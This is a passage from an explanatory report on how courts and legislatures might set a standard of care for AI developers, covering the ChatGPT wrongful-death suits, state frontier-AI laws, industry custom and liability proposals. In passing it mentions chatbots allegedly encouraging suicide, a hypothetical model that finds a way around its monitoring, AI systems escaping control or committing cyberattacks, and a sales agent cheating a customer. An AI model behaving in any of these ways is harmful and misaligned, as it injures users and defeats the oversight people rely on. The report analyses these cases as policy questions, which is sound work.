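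Private plaintiffs can use that law only if they have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's highest court held that an organization can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to counter the practice it is challenging, so the nonprofits may have standing. The nonprofits cannot win damages, so the defendants can offer them less in a settlement than they can offer a bereaved family. The nonprofits also have a lasting interest in the rule.

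The suit could produce a standard close to Hand's formula, because one test that California courts use for unfairness weighs a practice's usefulness against the harm it causes. But the plaintiffs have asked for so much that a judge has an easy reason to refuse. Judges seldom stop an entire industry over harm that has not happened yet, and many would leave that decision to legislators. If the judge dismisses the suit and the nonprofits appeal, a higher court could set a precedent, though on facts much less favorable to plaintiffs than the Raines'.

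### Changes to ChatGPT

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about users in crisis, in which it acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. A week later it announced parental controls, one of the measures the Raines had asked for, and introduced them that September. In October, after consulting more than 170 mental health clinicians, it changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to signs of suicide, psychosis and emotional dependence. In early 2026 it began estimating users' ages from their behavior.

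The timing suggests that the Raines' suit at least sped up the parental controls. In the post, OpenAI said recent cases had led it to share more about its plans immediately, which implies that some plans already existed. OpenAI faced other pressures at almost the same time, including the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry and the Senate hearing at which both Garcia and Matthew Raine testified. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these mattered. A settlement cannot have been the cause, because OpenAI had not reported one with any of the families.

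OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o is even harder to attribute to the suits. The company had tried to replace the model in August 2025, before the Raines sued, but restored it for paying customers within days because many of them missed it. When OpenAI finally withdrew it from ChatGPT, the company said only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. The earlier reversal shows that some users valued the same warmth that the families call a defect, and Hand's formula can easily miss what those users lose when it is removed.

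The families may still be able to use these changes as evidence. California's highest court held in 1974 that the usual bar on using a company's later improvements as evidence does not apply to strict product liability claims. If Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a product, the families could show a jury the parental controls as evidence that a safer design was possible.

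## Standards of care from statutes, industry practice and draft principles

Courts can judge a developer's care without a judgment from an earlier AI case. A judge can base the standard on a safety law that the developer broke or on precautions that its competitors take, and may later be able to use principles that legal scholars are drafting. These sources can exist even if every family settles. But until a judge applies them, developers have to guess how much they require.

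### Breaking a safety law

Four of the families suing OpenAI rely on negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety law can establish carelessness. *Martin v. Herzog* (1920) concerned a man who died when a car hit the buggy he was driving at night without lights. New York's highest court held that driving without the lights a statute required was negligence in itself, so jurors could not decide that an unlit buggy was safe enough.

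The rule applies only if the legislature wanted to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect people like the plaintiff. In *Gorris v. Scott*, an 1874 English case, waves washed sheep off a ship whose owner had ignored an order to keep them in pens. Pens would have saved the sheep, but the sheep's owner lost the case because the order was meant to stop disease from spreading.

States differ in how much weight they give a statutory violation. New York generally treats breaking a state safety statute as negligence in itself. California presumes negligence but lets the defendant rebut the presumption. Illinois treats the violation as evidence of negligence that a jury can weigh against the other evidence.

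Suppose a state required medical chatbots to check every dose, and the developer in the overdose example left out the check. The user could show a lack of care without estimating any of the quantities in Hand's formula. A developer that included the check could still be found negligent, because, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient.

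### What four state laws require

| Law | In force from | Main duties | Who can sue under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | Attorney general |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Maintain a suicide protocol; remind known minors to take breaks | Injured people |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general |
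| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 | Duties similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney general |

Three of these laws concern frontier models, which they define by the computing power used in training. Their main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk." *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escapes control.

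A family that lost one child after conversations with a chatbot would therefore be in much the same position as the owner of the sheep. A hospital patient injured in a cyberattack by an AI agent would have a better claim. If the attack injured only ten people, the developer could argue that the legislature was concerned with larger disasters, and the patient could reply that the same precautions prevent attacks of every size.

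Another difficulty is that developers write their own frameworks. California's SB 53 lists ten subjects to cover, including security and outside testing, but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them. Developers have a reason to promise little, because they can comply by following a weak framework and would break the law by missing a step in a strict one. Both SB 53 and the amended bill from the New York State Senate (2026) include a finding that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks." A lawyer could quote that finding in court, but the judge would still have to decide what care is proportional.

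SB 243 is much closer to the families' claims. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) requires companies to have a protocol to keep companion chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Companies must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An injured person can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus attorney's fees. If a court counted each missed reminder as a separate violation, damages for 30 of them would be at least $30,000.

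However, SB 243 does not specify how often the protocol has to work. A company could technically comply with a protocol that fails in long conversations, and a jury would still have to decide whether a careful company would have relied on it. The duties toward minors also apply only if the company knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason to avoid finding out. Many of the alleged injuries in the ChatGPT suits occurred in 2025, before the law took effect.

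Victims may be able to use the other three laws as evidence even though they cannot sue under them. WSGR Data Advisor notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits, while SB 53 has no equivalent clause. Developers will probably argue that using a violation to prove negligence amounts to a private suit. The best reply is that the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* leaves all existing rights and remedies in place. Both California laws have similar clauses. The 2025 version of New York's act also had one, and the rewritten act keeps a section with the same title.

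The answer could matter more than the official penalties. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York cut the act's maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. By comparison, the jury in *Benavides* held Tesla liable for $243 million over one crash.

The frontier laws will also produce evidence, though the public will see only part of it. The three states keep incident reports out of public records and will publish only anonymous totals, which are much less useful to other developers than the crash investigators' report on Uber. Audits will be more open in Illinois, where a developer will have to publish a redacted copy of each report and keep the full version, which a plaintiff could request in discovery. But the auditor checks whether the developer complied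 with the law, not whether its precautions were good enough.

Ramakrishnan notes that a separate California law, AB 316, prohibits defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove her claim.

### *The T.J. Hooper* and industry custom

In March 1928, two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug owners did not supply them, although reliable receivers were available at low cost. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner responsible. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

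This rule matters for an industry with only a few leading companies, which can easily copy one another's omissions. Even if no developer checked users' ages, a plaintiff could show that a workable check was available and cheap. If one developer did check, the plaintiff's case would be easier, as it was for the *Benavides* plaintiffs when they pointed to General Motors. The judge in *Walters*, by contrast, relied on unrebutted evidence that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors.

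Industry custom would have more influence if it set the legal standard for AI developers, as it traditionally did for doctors. Ramakrishnan cites two law professors, Bryan Choi and Chinmayi Sharma, who have suggested such a professional standard. It would give companies clearer guidance once customs had formed, but little before then, and it could later protect a careless industry from the kind of criticism Hand made.

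The California and New York legislatures found that the major developers had already made publishing a safety framework an "industry best practice." A plaintiff could use that finding against a developer that publishes no framework, but it would not help her prove what a framework should contain.

### Frameworks, tests and pauses as evidence

Both sides in the Raines' suit rely on the same safety tests. OpenAI's answer to their complaint, which Ramakrishnan quotes, cites a published safety scorecard as proof that GPT-4o passed thorough testing, including tests related to users' mental health. The Raines allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release the model a day before a Google product. A jury would need to know what the tests covered, especially whether they included conversations as long as Adam Raine's.

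A published framework can also be evidence for either side. A developer that followed a detailed framework can show that it considered the danger in advance, and a plaintiff can point to any step the developer skipped. Courts are usually reluctant to treat a company's own rules as the legal standard, because that would penalize companies for aiming higher than the law requires. SB 53 weakens this objection by making it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework.

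Suppose a developer pauses training because a model has found a way around its monitoring. If the developer repairs the monitoring before resuming, the pause is good evidence of care. If it resumes without a repair and the model later injures someone, the pause proves that the developer knew about the danger, which could support punitive damages. The injured person could also cite a competitor's pause to show that stopping was practical. Courts generally don't allow later improvements as proof of negligence, so she probably couldn't use a pause that the defendant began after her injury for that purpose.

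### Draft principles, federal bills and the EU directive

The American Law Institute, whose 1965 rule on product liability helped Borel's family, began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024. The institute is best known for its Restatements, which organize rules that courts have already developed. The AI project will instead produce Principles, which the institute can address to courts when a field is too new to have much established law. Courts could adopt them one state at a time, as they did with the 1965 rule, which went further than most courts had gone. The project can therefore proceed despite the shortage of AI judgments, but the drafters have fewer tested rules to choose from.

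Congress could act faster by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. That would settle the dispute over products and services, which Conway and Kuhl resolved differently, but juries would still have to decide whether a particular design was defective.

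The SAFE AI Act, a newer proposal that is only a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that liability applied without fault, courts would not need to define reasonable care in those cases. The evaluators' findings could still help a jury in an ordinary negligence suit.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI systems. Injured people do not have to prove that the company was careless. A court must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The second presumption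 works much like negligence per se, so the EU AI Act's safety requirements could affect who wins.

National courts in the EU can also send questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice during a case. The answers bind courts in every member state, but if the parties settle before the Court of Justice replies, it normally removes the question from its docket.

### Proposals to widen negligence

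Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main form of liability for AI developers but change two of its rules. The first change concerns injuries that negligence law mostly ignores, such as purely financial loss. If a careless developer releases an AI sales agent that cheats a customer, the traditional rule is that the developer owed her no duty of care, because she lost only money. Ramakrishnan compares this with a famous stock trader whose escaped parrot talks about the markets. Anyone who loses money by following the parrot's advice cannot sue the trader, and current doctrine treats the sales agent the same way.

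He proposes a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them, such as fraud. This is narrower than a duty to prevent all financial or emotional harm, which could make a company liable for retiring a chatbot its users loved. His best precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee who had cheated them. The comparison is reasonable, but the court emphasized that the bank knew or should have known about that employee's past conduct, and a developer may have no similar warning about a new model.

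The second change would help plaintiffs prove negligence. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury could find the developer negligent without expert testimony or other evidence of what the developer did wrong. A stronger version would make the developer prove it had been careful. Courts already allow a similar inference for some accidents that rarely happen without negligence.

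Letting a jury infer negligence from the malfunction would make lawsuits cheaper and settlements larger, but it could leave the standard of care less clear. The jury would not have to identify a missing precaution, and the plaintiff would have less reason to look for one. Ramakrishnan accepts part of this objection, but replies that it would be unfair to burden an injured person with extra costs so that the public can learn more, and that lawyers would still look for evidence of fault to win punitive damages.

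The law professor Gabriel Weil wants strict liability instead. In his view, negligence law fails when a model behaves dangerously in ways that nobody could have predicted or prevented, because a court cannot name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be negligent. He has found no AI developer that has argued in its defense that a model's misconduct was impossible to prevent.

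He also suggests changes that only legislatures could make. One would impose extra damages on a developer that injured someone and had failed to investigate or disclose the incident. Another would impose additional liability on a developer that caused a catastrophe after leaving out a precaution that at least one comparable developer used. The second idea goes well beyond *The T.J. Hooper*, since a single competitor's practice would be enough to trigger the liability. Developers would know exactly where to look for guidance, but the rule might discourage each of them from being the first to disclose a new safeguard.

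### The case for limiting liability

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that broad tort liability could end the software industry's rapid growth. He points out that rocket launches, COVID vaccines and internet platforms benefited from legal limits on liability. Software companies have mostly relied on contracts in which users accept the product as is. Ball doubts that this protection will last for AI, and he considers doing nothing the riskiest choice for developers because judges could impose strict liability without a legislative vote.

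One compromise he considers is a safe harbor, under which companies or a standards body would agree on best practices and nobody could sue a developer that followed them. A company with a better idea could ignore the practices and accept the risk of a lawsuit. This would answer the complaint that developers do not know what the law requires, but it would reverse *The T.J. Hooper*, because a whole industry could lag behind and remain protected. How well the compromise works depends on who writes the practices and how often they revise them.

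Ball's preferred system would go further by having AI programs negotiate a contract between the developer and its business customer that assigned the risks. Participating developers would be immune from tort claims. A florist might get more generous terms than a hospital. The system suits companies that can compare terms and buy insurance, but it does much less for people who never agreed to anything, such as the families in Tumbler Ridge. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for such people, but they would have no part in the negotiation. He also accepts that contracts alone would probably not cover catastrophes.

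### How an uncertain standard affects care

Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that a vague rule can lead companies to take either too much care or too little. An extra precaution reduces a company's chance of losing in court as well as the chance of an accident, so it can be worth buying even when it costs more than the harm it prevents. But a careless company may escape liability, which makes carelessness cheaper.

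The dosage check illustrates both effects. Without a check, the chance of a $6 million overdose is 5 percent a year. A light check costs $50,000 a year and cuts the chance to 2 percent. A standard check costs $100,000 and cuts it to 1 percent, and an extra check costs $125,000 and cuts it to 0.7 percent. The second column of the table adds the cost of each check to the expected harm that remains. The total is lowest for the standard check, so society should want that one.

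| Check | Cost plus all expected harm | Developer's cost, clear standard | Developer's cost, slightly uncertain | Developer's cost, very uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $180,000 |
| Light | $170,000 | $170,000 | $170,000 | **$116,000** |
| Standard | **$160,000** | **$100,000** | $130,000 | $130,000 |
| Extra | $167,000 | $125,000 | **$125,000** | $143,900 |

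If courts clearly require the standard check, a developer that uses it pays no damages, so it chooses that check.

Now suppose the standard is slightly uncertain. After an overdose, a developer that used the standard check has a 50 percent chance of being liable. It would certainly be liable with less care and certainly not liable with the extra check. The extra check becomes the developer's cheapest choice, even though it costs $25,000 more than the standard check and prevents only $18,000 more harm.

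If the legal standard is very uncertain, the chance of liability might be 60 percent with no check, 55 percent with the light one, 50 percent with the standard one and 45 percent with the extra one. More care now reduces the chance of liability only slightly, and the developer expects to pay for only about half the harm. It chooses the light check, which saves it $50,000 but allows another $60,000 of harm.

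### Settlement, insurance and insolvency

A developer that expects to settle will take too little care if it pays less than the full loss and the amount doesn't depend on how careful it was. If it settled every overdose claim for half the user's loss, the light check would again be the cheapest, at $110,000. Malpractice settlements vary with the quality of care, but they rely on established customs that chatbot developers still lack.

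If a developer paid extra to avoid a precedent, settling every claim for one and a half times the loss, the extra check would cost it $188,000 in total and the standard one $190,000. It would then choose the extra check and be slightly too careful. Settling can therefore lead to too much care as well as too little.

Insurance makes developers more likely to take too little care unless the insurer monitors them. If an insurer covered 90 percent of any damages and charged the same premium whatever the developer did, skipping the standard check would cost the developer only $30,000 a year in uninsured damages. The developer would not pay $100,000 for the check, however clear the law was. The insurer could correct this by requiring the check or charging more without it, but it would first need to know which precautions work.

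The prospect of bankruptcy has a similar effect on the largest risks, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets choosing among three safety programs for a model that could cause $200 billion of damage. The table's last column assumes that the developer is always liable if the catastrophe happens.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus all expected harm | Cost plus developer's expected loss |
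|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive program is by far the best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a better incentive because it can avoid liability by being careful. On these figures, he is right about the advanced program, which would cost the developer $50 million in total if a court would clearly excuse a developer that used it, compared with $60 million for the basic one. But no liability rule would lead this developer to spend $200 million on the comprehensive program when the basic one costs it $60 million.

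Uncertainty could remove even the smaller benefit. If the developer expected a jury to excuse the advanced program only half the time, that program's total cost would rise to $62.5 million, and the basic one would again be cheaper. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or independent experts to ensure that developers investigate and reduce such risks before anyone is hurt.
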